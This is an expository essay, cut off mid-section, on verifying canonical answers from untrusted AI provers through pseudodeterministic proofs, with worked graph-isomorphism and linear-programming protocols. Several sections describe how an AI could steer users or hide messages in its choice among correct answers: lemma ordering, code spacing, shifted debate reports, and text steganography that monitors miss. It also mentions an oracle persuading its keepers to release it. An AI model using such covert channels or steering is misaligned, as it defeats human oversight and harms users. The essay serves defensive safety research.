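# Prospects for Canonical-Answer Verification with Untrusted AI Provers

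## What is a canonical answer, and why demand one from an untrusted AI?

A canonical answer is the one that a rule, fixed before anyone asks the question, selects from all the correct answers. Many questions have many correct answers. A theorem can have many proofs, a city can have many routes between two addresses, and many programs can meet the same software specification. Usually people don't mind which one they get. The choice starts to matter when the answerer is far more capable than the asker and may have aims of its own, because it can be correct every time and still pick whichever correct answer suits those aims.

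AI safety researchers have studied this problem mostly for oracle AIs, which are restricted to answering questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes an oracle as a confined system with no physical manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages. Part of the appeal is political, because groups with opposed values would never agree on what an autonomous AI should do, but they could agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. The paper also warns that an oracle could persuade its keepers to release it, or give them brilliant technology with an undetectable flaw.

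One response is to stop trusting the oracle and require evidence for each answer. This arrangement comes from theoretical computer science. A powerful but untrusted prover, here the AI, supplies an answer together with evidence. A much weaker but trusted program, the verifier, checks the evidence and releases either an answer or nothing. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a post that proposes using a boxed AI in this way, sets the demanding goal that the prover and verifier together output only information the question already determines, or nothing.

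### Why a weak verifier can check a strong prover

The arrangement depends on answers being much easier to check than to find. A recent case from mathematics shows how large the difference can be. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with the company's AI model, Claude, for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for any person to read in full, and is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Two independently written checking programs accepted it in about 28 minutes and about 3 minutes, as Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reported.

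The trusted part of such a system can be small. In Lean, a short section of code called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. The people who ran the checks also took a precaution suited to an untrusted prover by working on an inert export of the proof, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes as a way to stay isolated from any malicious code in the original files.

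In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Can a van visit these 50 addresses in under 200 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone can add up the distances along a proposed route. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is every route at least 200 kilometres long?" is in coNP, because a single route under 200 kilometres refutes it, but nobody knows a general way to confirm a "yes" with a short certificate.

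### What a correctness check leaves open

People who consult an oracle often want a route, a proof or a program rather than a yes or a no. Computer scientists call the task of finding such an answer a search problem. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) defines a search problem as a relation R, a set of pairs (x, y) in which x is a question and y is a valid answer to it. A correctness check determines only whether (x, y) belongs to R.

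The request "Name a prime between 100 and 200" has 21 valid answers, and a verifier that tests only for correctness will release any of them. The verifier would not detect an AI that chose 151 for some reason of its own, or one that used a sequence of primes to send a message to somebody outside who knew how to read it. Each prime in such a message can carry a little over four bits.

This is harmless with primes, but less so when the answer is a computer program or a research plan. *Unexploitable search*, a post on this weakness, warns that a misaligned AI could select correct solutions that open the way to later attacks or contain concealed information for later misbehaviour. The first risk is steering, which means choosing among valid answers to serve an aim the questioner does not share. The second is hidden signalling, which means using the choice to carry a message. The AI safety researcher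 Paul Christiano described the basic difficulty in 2010 in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. A follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, looked for a way to leave the AI no control over its answer beyond whether it is correct.

A canonical rule leaves only one acceptable answer in the prime example. If the rule is to give the smallest prime above 100, the answer must be 101, which anyone can confirm by hand. It is prime because it is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and 11 × 11 is already larger than 101. It is the smallest because no whole number lies between 100 and 101. If the AI offers 103, the verifier tests the smaller candidates, finds that 101 is prime, and rejects 103 even though it is also a prime above 100.

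A question with exactly one valid answer needs no rule for choosing a canonical one. As Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (2012) point out in *On the possibilities and limitations of pseudodeterministic algorithms*, that answer is automatically canonical. Examples include yes-or-no questions and requests for the prime factors of a number in increasing order. For such questions, checking that the answer is correct is enough.

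For the rest, a canonical rule makes the verifier's job harder, by more than the prime example suggests. The verifier has to establish that the answer is valid and also that no valid answer comes before it. In the van example, suppose the rule is "of all routes under 200 kilometres, the first in alphabetical order". A few additions show that a route is short enough, but the claim that no earlier route would do is a coNP-type claim about an enormous number of routes that nobody has looked at. Goldwasser and colleagues observe the same of logical formulas. Given a list of true-or-false settings, a computer can quickly check that they make a formula true, but there is no known polynomial-time check that they are the first such settings in dictionary order. A certificate that the prover simply hands over may therefore not be enough.

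### The definition of a pseudodeterministic proof

An interactive proof replaces the single certificate with a conversation. The verifier sends the prover challenges that depend on random coin tosses, and a prover defending a false claim will fail with high probability. For example, a colour-blind person can test whether two balls differ in colour by hiding them, swapping them or not at random, and asking a friend with normal colour vision whether they were swapped. A friend who sees no difference can only guess, and will very likely guess wrong at least once if the test is repeated enough times.

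Goldwasser and colleagues joined this method to the idea of a canonical answer. In their definition the verifier V runs in polynomial time and may toss coins. The prover may follow any strategy at all, with unlimited computing power. At the end V either outputs an answer or refuses, and the symbol for a refusal is ⊥. A search problem R has a pseudodeterministic proof if there is a function s that assigns to every answerable question x one valid answer, so that (x, s(x)) is in R, and if V meets three conditions:

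1. For every x that has an answer, some prover makes V output s(x) with probability at least 2/3.
2. For every x that has an answer, and for every prover, V outputs either s(x) or ⊥ with probability at least 2/3.
3. For every x that has no answer, and for every prover, V outputs ⊥ with probability at least 2/3.

The probabilities are over V's coin tosses. The function s depends only on the question, so neither the coin tosses nor the prover can affect which answer is canonical.

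The first condition rules out a verifier that refuses everything. The second protects against an untrusted AI. An ordinary interactive proof for a search problem must reject invalid answers, such as 102 in the prime example. A pseudodeterministic proof must also reject valid but non-canonical answers, such as 103. It must do so against every possible prover, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about the AI's goals or ability. The third condition covers requests with no valid answer, such as "Name a prime between 200 and 210", which V should refuse whatever the AI sends.

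The definition does not force the prover to cooperate. An AI that sends nonsense or nothing will get a refusal, which the second condition allows. The definition also does not require s(x) to be a good answer by any standard beyond validity. "Smallest" is a convenient rule for primes, but any other function from questions to valid answers would also work, provided that V can enforce it.

A one-in-three chance of failure would be too high in practice, but repetition can make it as small as desired. V runs the whole protocol k times with fresh coins and releases an answer only if more than half of the runs produced it. With an honest prover, each run gives s(x) with probability at least 2/3, so s(x) should win a clear majority. With a dishonest prover, each run gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3, whatever happened in earlier runs, so a wrong answer is very unlikely to reach half.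 (Requiring all the runs to agree would keep out wrong answers more reliably, but an honest prover would then almost never get an answer through.) By a standard probability bound, the chance of either failure is no more than e^(−k/18), which is below one in a million after 250 runs and below one in a trillion after 500. Goldreich and colleagues note that, for algorithms, reducing the error from 1/3 to some smaller δ multiplies the work required by a factor of order log(1/δ). Under the bound above, each extra factor of ten in reliability takes about 41 more runs.

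### How such a proof differs from a pseudodeterministic algorithm

The word "pseudodeterministic" described algorithms before it described these proofs. Gat and Goldwasser (2011), in *Probabilistic Search Algorithms with Unique Answers and Their Cryptographic Applications*, introduced Bellagio algorithms, which are randomised but return the same correct answer on almost every run. According to *Pseudodeterministic Communication Complexity* (2025), Huynh and Nordström arrived at the idea independently in 2012, under the name "consistent algorithms". In the later standard definition, an algorithm A is pseudodeterministic if there is a canonical function s such that A outputs s(x) with probability at least 2/3 on every question x.

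Most randomised algorithms do not behave like this. The usual way to find a large prime is to draw random numbers of the required size and test each one until a prime turns up. For primes of n binary digits, the expected number of draws grows only in proportion to n, and *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) uses this to show that the method runs in polynomial time and can produce every prime of that size. Two people who run it will therefore almost certainly get different primes. Goldreich and colleagues count this disagreement as a drawback. A pseudodeterministic algorithm almost always gives separate parties the same result, even when they toss different coins. Gat and Goldwasser had practical uses in mind, including checking computations delegated to other machines and generating the public numbers on which cryptographic systems rely.

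Settling on one answer can be much harder than finding some answer. *Polynomial-Time Pseudodeterministic Construction of Primes* (2023) gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that outputs a canonical prime of n binary digits, but guarantees success only for infinitely many values of n, not for every n. For some other problems, settling on one answer is impossible. Goldreich and colleagues consider the problem of taking an n-bit question and outputting a 2n-bit string that no program much shorter than the string can generate. Tossing 2n coins gives a valid string at least 99% of the time. But an algorithm that produced the same string on most runs would, together with the n-bit question, amount to a short program for that string, so the string would be invalid.

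A pseudodeterministic algorithm protects only against variation in the answer caused by random coin flips, and only when whoever runs it follows the instructions. An untrusted AI told to run one could instead report whichever valid answer it prefers, and a correctness check would not detect this because that answer is also correct. A verifier that could run the algorithm itself would not need the AI, but people consult an oracle about problems they cannot solve with the computers they trust. As Goldwasser and colleagues describe it, the algorithm has to *find* the canonical answer, while the proof has to *prove* to a weak verifier that an answer is canonical, even when the prover is malicious.

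In 2017, Goldwasser and colleagues also described a situation without AI where people need the same protection. Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method by which two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line, requires a public prime p and a number g whose powers produce every non-zero remainder on division by p. An authority has to choose both numbers. Users can check that p is prime and that g has the required property, but they may still suspect that the authority chose this pair because it knows a trapdoor, a secret weakness that lets it read their messages. If the authority could prove that the pair is canonical, users would have no reason for this suspicion, because the authority would have had no choice to abuse. Goldwasser and colleagues had no specific protocol for this purpose and left finding one as an open problem.

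## What can an AI do with its choice among correct answers?

An AI that is free to choose among correct answers can use that choice to steer its users or send a hidden message. In May 2025, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Unexploitable search*, which puts both risks into one formal model.

In their model, each question x comes from a known distribution. The AI returns an answer y, and a known reward function R(x, y) gives it a score between 0 and 1. For a search problem, R can simply be 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The AI has to keep its average score close to the best that an efficient system can achieve. Within that limit it has one of two goals:

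1. It may want to maximise a second reward function S, which it keeps secret. This is steering.
2. It may want its choice of y to carry extra bits z that have nothing to do with x. This is hidden signalling.

Pfau and Irving describe an AI that advises researchers on which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice is sound, but the AI consistently fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. A commenter on the post objected that this is ordinary underperformance. If scorers can recognise an omission once somebody points it out, they will prefer the fuller answer, and the AI that kept quiet will lose reward. The commenter thought the central case was an answer that does well on everything anyone can check but also contains, say, a subtle security hole. That seems right, and it narrows the problem to differences that R does not measure.

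### Does blocking messages also block steering?

Pfau and Irving worry more about steering than signalling, but the definition of steering depends on S, which is awkward to reason about because only the AI knows what it is. The definition of signalling does not mention S. They argue that a solution to signalling would roughly cover steering too, because an AI that cannot use its answers as a high-capacity channel will find it hard to optimise anything else with them.

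Suppose an AI can choose whether its users get a program with a hidden flaw or one without. It could use that choice to send one bit to an accomplice, with the flawed program meaning 1 and the sound one meaning 0. An AI that can steer outcomes can therefore also send signals, so a protocol that prevented all signalling would also prevent steering.

The argument is much weaker for a protocol that only limits the length of the message, since one bit is enough to plant the flaw. More generally, if a fraction p of the valid answers would serve the AI's secret aim, the AI needs about log₂(1/p) bits of choice to pick one of those instead of a random valid answer. That is 1 bit if half the answers would serve the aim, and about 10 bits if only one in a thousand would. A limit of 100 bits per answer would rule out long messages but hardly hinder steering.

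An AI that always picks the flawed program steers the outcome without sending a message, because a choice that never varies gives an accomplice no information. An inspector who finds no hidden messages in the AI's answers therefore cannot conclude that there is no steering. Pfau and Irving's claim still holds for protocols that take the choice away.

### Steering by choice of constants: Dual_EC_DRBG

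Dual_EC_DRBG is a well-documented case of suspected steering in cryptography. It is a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a little true randomness into a long supply of numbers that outsiders should be unable to predict. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made it a standard in 2006. The generator relies on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve with a rule for adding its points together. One way to produce Q is to multiply P by a secret number. The multiplication is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the secret number from P and Q. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains that anyone who holds that number can predict all the generator's later outputs from a single one.

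Such a number exists however the designers picked Q. The points P and Q look the same whether or not anyone knows the secret number, so examining them could not show whether the standard was safe.

In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that it could also have been generated "like a(nother) canonical G", where G is the curve's standard starting point. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which had supplied the generator, had blocked this idea, and Johnson was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Bernstein and colleagues note that a canonical Q would have made it much harder for the designers to know the secret number.

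Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible back door in 2007. NIST kept the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST removed the generator from its draft guidance in 2014, and NIST (2015) described the removal as one of the most significant changes in the final revision. The choice of Q is a closer parallel to an AI's choice among valid answers than the choice of the generator itself, which was never one of many equally good designs because it was slow and its output was measurably biased.

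Goldwasser and colleagues suggested defending Diffie–Hellman with a proof that the authority's numbers are canonical, and the same defence would suit a case like this. Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden returned to the idea in *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2020), though they do not mention Dual_EC_DRBG. They want the proof to be "doubly efficient", so that the authority can produce it in polynomial time and users can check it faster than they could find any solution themselves. Their protocols are for other problems, such as linear programming, so for cryptographic parameters this remains a proposal. For Q, a public recipe that anyone could rerun might have been enough.

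Who writes the recipe also matters. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) analysed an attacker who knows of a secret weakness in some elliptic curves and wants one of those curves to become a standard. They found that the difficulty of the attack depends on the public's criteria for accepting a curve. If any reasonable-sounding recipe will do, the attacker can try one after another until one produces a weak curve.

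### How much can a choice carry?

If a question has N valid answers, the AI's choice among them can carry at most log₂ N bits, because the AI picks one of N possibilities. The AI can reach this limit if it and the reader have agreed in advance how to number the answers. The bits add up over a series of questions.

N can be enormous even when the answers hardly differ. Suppose a proof uses 1,000 independent lemmas, or intermediate results. A proof checker will accept them in any order. Five lemmas have 120 possible orders, enough to assign a different one to each letter of the alphabet. A thousand lemmas have 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 orders, a number with 2,568 digits. Its base-2 logarithm is about 8,529, so the order alone can carry about 8,500 bits. At eight bits per character, that is enough for a message of roughly 1,000 characters, which has no effect on whether the proof is correct.

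A verifier could close this channel by sorting the lemmas before it releases the proof, but the AI would still choose which lemmas to use, what to call them and how to prove each one. Computer programs leave similar freedom. Pfau and Irving reject a hashing method for removing this freedom because, they suggest, practical tasks may leave thousands of bits or more, since a model can vary the spacing, comments and variable names across hundreds of lines of code.

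### Correct answers that reveal a hidden bit

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a small search problem in which correct answers give away a secret. The question is a list of N entries, some of them marked, and a valid answer is the position of any marked entry. The secret is a bit Q. If Q is 0, the first half of the list has 3m marks and the second half has m. If Q is 1, these numbers are swapped. An honest program checks random positions until it finds a mark, then reports that position.

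Every answer from this program is correct. Its running time doesn't reveal Q, because the list has 4m marks whether Q is 0 or 1, and the program needs N/(4m) looks on average. But the reported position falls in the second half with probability 1/4 if Q is 0 and 3/4 if Q is 1. One answer gives only about 0.19 bits of information to someone who started with no idea of Q. After 21 independent runs on the same list, guessing Q from the half that came up more often is right more than 99% of the time.

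The honest program is not designed to send a message. In a second version, Holland and colleagues let the program decide how often to look in each half. It can then signal a 1 by looking slightly more often in the second half, or a 0 by looking slightly more often in the first, and its answers are all still correct. An AI that already knew where the marks were could choose the half outright and send a full bit with each answer, or choose freely among the 4m marks and send log₂(4m) bits.

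A canonical rule such as "report the first marked position" would leave the AI no influence over what its answer reveals. The answer would still reveal something about the list, since the first mark tends to come sooner when the first half has three times as many marks as the second.

### Leaks through an honest debate

The paper's main result is about AI debate, a method in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker verifier. In the version that Holland and colleagues analyse, a prover claims that a long randomised computation outputs 1 with probability at least 2/3. At each step of the computation, the prover reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and the bit is then drawn at random with that probability. An opposing AI can challenge a report it thinks is inaccurate, and the verifier settles the challenge by taking its own samples. If there is no challenge, the verifier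 accepts the last bit as the verdict.

Both AIs can only estimate the probabilities, so the verifier has to tolerate small errors. A prover with a secret bit can exploit this by shifting all its reports slightly up for one value of the bit and slightly down for the other. Holland and colleagues prove that small enough shifts change the prover's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. But until it levels off, the information that the debate reveals about the bit grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps. They compare this to a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, which a prover could win with true evidence selected to also point to neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about.

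The leak proved by the theorem is slow. The guarantee about winning covers only shifts Δ below 1/(16d), where d depends on the computation and is at least 150. Δ must therefore be under 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps, which together leak a single secret bit. A cleverer prover might leak faster, but the theorem does not show that.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let the opposing AI challenge the average error over the last W reports. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but leaves a constant shift in place. The check catches shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, so a window 100 times as long catches shifts a tenth of the size, but the verifier has to do more work. A prover with a shift that large wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased prover with a true claim still wins at least three in five. The theorem assumes that the shift always goes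 in the same direction, so it does not cover a prover that alternates between up and down in a pattern its reader knows.

A yes-or-no verdict is already canonical, so requiring canonical answers would not close this channel. The leak is in the transcript (all the messages the parties exchange), which a pseudodeterministic proof also has.

### Hidden messages in the output of language models

Language models can hide messages in ordinary text when asked to. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,200 responses from three models instructed to conceal a private message in a normal reply. In 706 responses, they found the message in a pattern that the instructions had not specified, and 675 of these came from one model, Gemini-3.5-Flash. In another test, they gave all three models the same 158 texts with hidden messages and the encoding rule. One model recovered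 157 of the messages, another 19, and the third only one. Because the models were following instructions, these results are not evidence that they hide messages on their own initiative, but they suggest that a model inspecting another model's answers could miss many hidden messages.

There is plenty of room for such messages, as the title of *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) indicates. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 countermeasures, though those counts do not show which side is ahead. The trend it describes, from methods that merely seem secure towards methods with a proof of security, is more worrying for an inspector.

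Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that classical methods of detecting hidden messages compare a suspicious text with a known distribution of innocent texts, which nobody has for a language model's reasoning. They propose comparing how useful the text is to readers who can decode it with how useful it is to those who cannot.

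Some signals may be unintended and unreadable. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) trained "student" models on the output of a "teacher" model. When a teacher told to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, students trained on those numbers chose the owl as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, a student picked up a teacher's harmful tendencies from its solutions to school mathematics problems, even though the researchers had first removed wrong answers and any visible signs of misbehaviour. About 8% of the student's replies to neutral questions were misaligned, and some endorsed murder. The rate for comparison models was below 1%.

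Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones, and a model that read the data without training on it did not show the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in two small open models. In those models, the effect depended on the settings of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small add-on to the model, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. They could not examine the training behind Cloud and colleagues' results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not publish the details. So the channel looks fragile, and it is a concern mainly where developers train new models on an oracle's answers.

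### Why a filter may not be enough

Developers could also place a filter between the AI and its users to block harmful answers. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that filters cannot work in every case. Starting from any language model, they construct a second one whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from those of the first, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. The second model hides such a puzzle in its random choices among plausible words, and the harmful content cannot be read until someone solves the puzzle.

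The proof does not show that such outputs are likely in practice. It relies on a measure of harm, invented for the proof, that depends on the solution to a puzzle no efficient filter could solve. Ball and colleagues also concede that the models in their related results on filtering prompts are contrived. The construction works only if the original model could have produced many different outputs, because the puzzle has to look like ordinary randomness in the wording. If the verifier releases only one possible answer to each question, it has no random choices in which to hide a puzzle.

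## How can a proof hold the AI to one answer?

To hold the AI to one answer, the verifier needs a proof that the answer is valid and a proof that no valid answer comes before it. The second proof is much harder, as the van example showed.

Goemans and colleagues describe a general way to split the non-existence claim into smaller claims. They write the answer y as a sequence of k parts, such as the stops on a route, and put answers in dictionary order. Any answer that comes before y must match y until some position, where it has an earlier entry. So for each position i, the AI has to prove that no valid answer starts with the first i − 1 parts of y and continues with something earlier than part i. If all k claims hold and y is valid, then y is the canonical answer.

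This replaces one question with many answers with a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which has one answer. Does any valid answer start with A? If not, does any start with B? Each "no" requires a proof that no such answer exists. The verifier's total time is the time to check that y is valid, plus k times the time to check one such proof.

The recipe works only when the AI can give those proofs, and nobody knows how to give them in a few messages for NP-complete problems such as the van example. But the AI can prove non-existence through a conversation for graph isomorphism, and with a written certificate for linear programming. Goemans and colleagues also apply the recipe to several other problems, such as 3-SUM, which asks for three numbers that add up to zero.

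### Graph isomorphism and the hidden shuffle

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of their vertices. An isomorphism matches the vertices of one graph to those of the other so that joined pairs go to joined pairs.

Two graphs often have more than one isomorphism between them. For example, two drawings of benzene's ring of six carbon atoms can be matched in 12 ways. If two graphs each have 50 vertices, and every pair of vertices within each graph is joined, all 50! matchings work, and an AI's choice among them can carry 214 bits of information.

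Checking a proposed isomorphism takes one pass over the edges. Finding one can be much harder. As *Combinatorial optimization with bounded subdeterminants* (2026) notes, nobody knows whether graph isomorphism has a polynomial-time algorithm or is NP-complete. Nor does anyone know a short certificate that would work for every pair of graphs that are *not* isomorphic. But Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a short conversation that does the same job:

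1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It renames the vertices of that graph at random and sends the result to the AI.
3. The AI replies with the graph it thinks the verifier chose.

This is the colour-blind person's test with graphs in place of balls. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough AI can always tell which. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks just like a shuffled copy of the other, so the AI can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

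The coin has to stay secret because an AI that could see or predict it would pass every test, including tests of false claims. The verifier therefore needs a source of randomness that the AI can't predict. A generator with a back door like the one suspected in Dual_EC_DRBG would be unsuitable.

### Finding the first isomorphism of a square

Goldwasser and colleagues use this test to prove that an isomorphism is the first in dictionary order. They give two versions of the protocol, and the one in their appendix is easier to follow by hand.

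Take a graph G with vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4, joined in the ring 1–2–3–4–1, and a graph H with vertices A, B, C and D, joined in the ring A–C–B–D–A. Both are squares. An isomorphism between them can be written as four letters, the partners of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. The eight isomorphisms are ACBD, ADBC, BCAD, BDAC, CADB, CBDA, DACB and DBCA. An AI free to choose among them could send three bits of information through its choice.

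The canonical answer is ACBD. No letter comes before A, so the first position needs no proof. The second letter is C, and B comes before C, so the AI has to prove that no isomorphism starts with AB. The third position needs no proof because B is the earliest letter left, and the last letter is forced.

To test the claim about AB, the verifier runs the hidden shuffle with two vertices tagged. If its coin selects G, it tags vertex 1 "first" and vertex 2 "second". If the coin selects H, it tags A "first" and B "second". It then renames the other two vertices at random and sends the graph to the AI. The tagged vertices are joined in G but not in H, so the AI can always tell which graph it received.

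Suppose the AI wants the verifier to release ADBC instead. ADBC is a valid isomorphism, but the AI also has to prove that no isomorphism starts with AC, which is false. The verifier flips a coin to decide whether to tag 1 and 2 in G or A and C in H. Either way, the AI receives a square in which the tagged vertices are neighbours and the other two have random names. The square doesn't reveal which graph the verifier chose, so the AI guesses correctly only half the time. After 20 repetitions, the verifier will almost certainly have received a wrong reply and will output ⊥.

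For graphs with n vertices, the AI has to prove at most n(n − 1)/2 such claims, and it can prove them all in parallel. The AI sends its isomorphism, the verifier sends all its shuffled graphs at once, and the AI sends all its replies. If the isomorphism is not the canonical one, the AI must defend a false claim about the first position where the two differ. The other tests don't help it do this, because they use separate coin flips and the AI could have generated those challenges itself.

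For two graphs with 50 vertices, the verifier sends less than four megabytes. There are at most 1,225 claims, which at 20 repetitions each require at most 24,500 shuffled graphs, and each graph takes 1,225 bits to describe. Twenty repetitions per claim are enough however many claims there are, because an AI can cheat only by winning every repetition of at least one false claim.

### Certifying all the symmetries at once

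The main version of the protocol works with automorphisms, which are isomorphisms from a graph to itself. A square has eight automorphisms, consisting of four rotations, each with or without a flip. Given any one isomorphism from G to H, applying each automorphism of G before it produces exactly the set of all isomorphisms from G to H. A verifier that has one isomorphism and all the automorphisms of G can therefore derive every possible answer.

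There may be too many automorphisms to list, but a few of them, called generators, can be combined to produce the rest. For the square, a quarter turn and one flip are enough.

The verifier can check the edges, so the AI cannot pass off a false automorphism, but it could leave out a real one. To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues use a method that Rudolf Mathon published in 1979, which works out a graph's automorphisms by comparing pairs of graphs. The number of pairs grows at most in proportion to n⁴. For each pair, the AI either supplies an isomorphism or passes the hidden-shuffle test to show that there is none. All the comparisons run in parallel, so the number of messages still does not grow with the size of the graphs.

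Once the verifier has the full set of automorphisms, it can convert any isomorphism into the canonical one by itself. Suppose the AI sends DBCA for the two squares.

1. The verifier looks for an automorphism of G that will give vertex 1 the earliest possible partner. A quarter turn sends vertex 1 to where vertex 4 was, and DBCA becomes ADBC.
2. The verifier now considers only automorphisms that leave vertex 1 in place, and looks for the earliest partner for vertex 2. Flipping the square to swap vertices 2 and 4 turns ADBC into ACBD.
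3. Only one automorphism leaves both 1 and 2 in place, the one that moves nothing, so the verifier stops and releases ACBD.

Any of the eight isomorphisms leads to the same result. At each step the verifier needs only one automorphism for each place the vertex could go, so it tries at most n candidates rather than the whole set.

The square also shows why the AI must not leave out any symmetries. If it could persuade the verifier that a square has only the four rotations, DBCA would end up as ADBC and BDAC as ACBD, so the AI would keep one bit of choice.

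Mathon's method needs many more comparisons than the vertex-by-vertex version, since 50⁴ is more than six million. But a certified set of automorphisms of G can be reused for every later question about G, whatever the other graph is.

### Who needs help with graph isomorphism?

An honest AI needs only enough computing power to solve graph isomorphism. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) gives the best algorithm so far, which takes n^O(log n) steps on any pair of graphs. It returns one isomorphism and generators for all the automorphisms of the first graph, which is what the AI must supply in the main version. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, and for 1,000 vertices, n^(log₂ n) is already about 10³⁰.

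The protocol relies on secret coins to keep its demands on the prover modest. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a general conversion can replace them with public coins, which the AI sees, but the converted protocol needs a far more powerful prover. They leave open whether a public-coin protocol could work with a prover that can only solve graph isomorphism.

People can usually solve graph isomorphism without the AI. *On the average-case complexity landscape for Tensor-Isomorphism-complete problems over finite fields* (2026) describes the problem as long known to be easy in practice, thanks to software such as Brendan McKay's nauty. Polynomial-time methods also work on almost all random graphs, in which a coin toss decides whether each pair of vertices is joined. Simple properties, such as how many neighbours a vertex has, distinguish most vertices.

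Programs like nauty can also canonise a graph, which means renaming its vertices in a standard way so that isomorphic graphs become identical. A user who canonises two isomorphic graphs G and H with the same deterministic program can find an isomorphism by matching the vertices that get the same new name. Running the program again will give the same isomorphism, and no prover can influence which one it is.

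This approach is too slow for some graphs. Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz cite a proof by Daniel Neuen and Pascal Schweitzer that a broad class of "individualisation-refinement" algorithms, which includes nauty, takes exponential time on certain graphs. These algorithms single out a vertex, work out what that implies for the others, and repeat. But the difficult graphs are specially constructed, and people comparing two molecules or two circuits will rarely meet one.

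Written certificates are another option for some graphs. *An algorithmic construction of Nullstellensatz certificates for graph automorphism groups* (2026) takes an algebraic approach and cites a 2023 proof system by Milan Banković, Ivan Drecun and Filip Marić for verifying that graphs are or are not isomorphic. Unlike a conversation that depends on secret coins, a written certificate can convince someone who reads it later.

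The protocol is therefore more valuable as a demonstration than as a tool. It shows that a weak verifier can confirm that no valid answer comes before a given one, even when nobody knows a short certificate for that fact.

### Linear programming and its certificates

Linear programming is closer to what people might ask an oracle. A company with limited labour and materials might want to know how much of each product to make to earn the most. In general, the task is to find non-negative numbers x₁, …, xₙ that make a weighted total c·x = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ as large as possible within a list of limits. The limits are written Ax ≤ b, where A is a table of numbers and each row gives one limit. A solution is feasible if it keeps within all the limits.

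Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. The dual is to find numbers y, one for each limit and none of them negative, that make b·y as small as possible subject to Aᵀy ≥ c, where Aᵀ is the table A with its rows and columns swapped. One can think of y as a set of prices for labour and materials, high enough that the resources in each product cost at least as much as the product earns. For any feasible x and y,

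c·x ≤ (Aᵀy)·x = y·(Ax) ≤ b·y.

So each feasible y gives an upper bound, b·y, on the value c·x of any feasible x. This is weak duality. By strong duality, if an optimum exists, the best x and the best y give the same value. An AI can therefore prove that x is optimal by sending a y with b·y = c·x. The verifier checks that both are feasible and that the values agree. This proof is short, and checking it takes no coin tosses or further messages.

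But a problem can have more than one optimal solution. Suppose the task is to maximise x₁ + x₂, subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The maximum is 1, and every point (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1 achieves it. The dual price y = 1 certifies that each of these points is optimal, so an AI that writes t to 100 decimal places can send 332 bits through its choice of digits.

### Breaking ties with a tiny bonus

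Goemans and colleagues use the lexicographically greatest optimum as the canonical answer. This is the optimal solution with the largest x₁, with ties broken by the largest x₂, and so on. In the example it is (1, 0).

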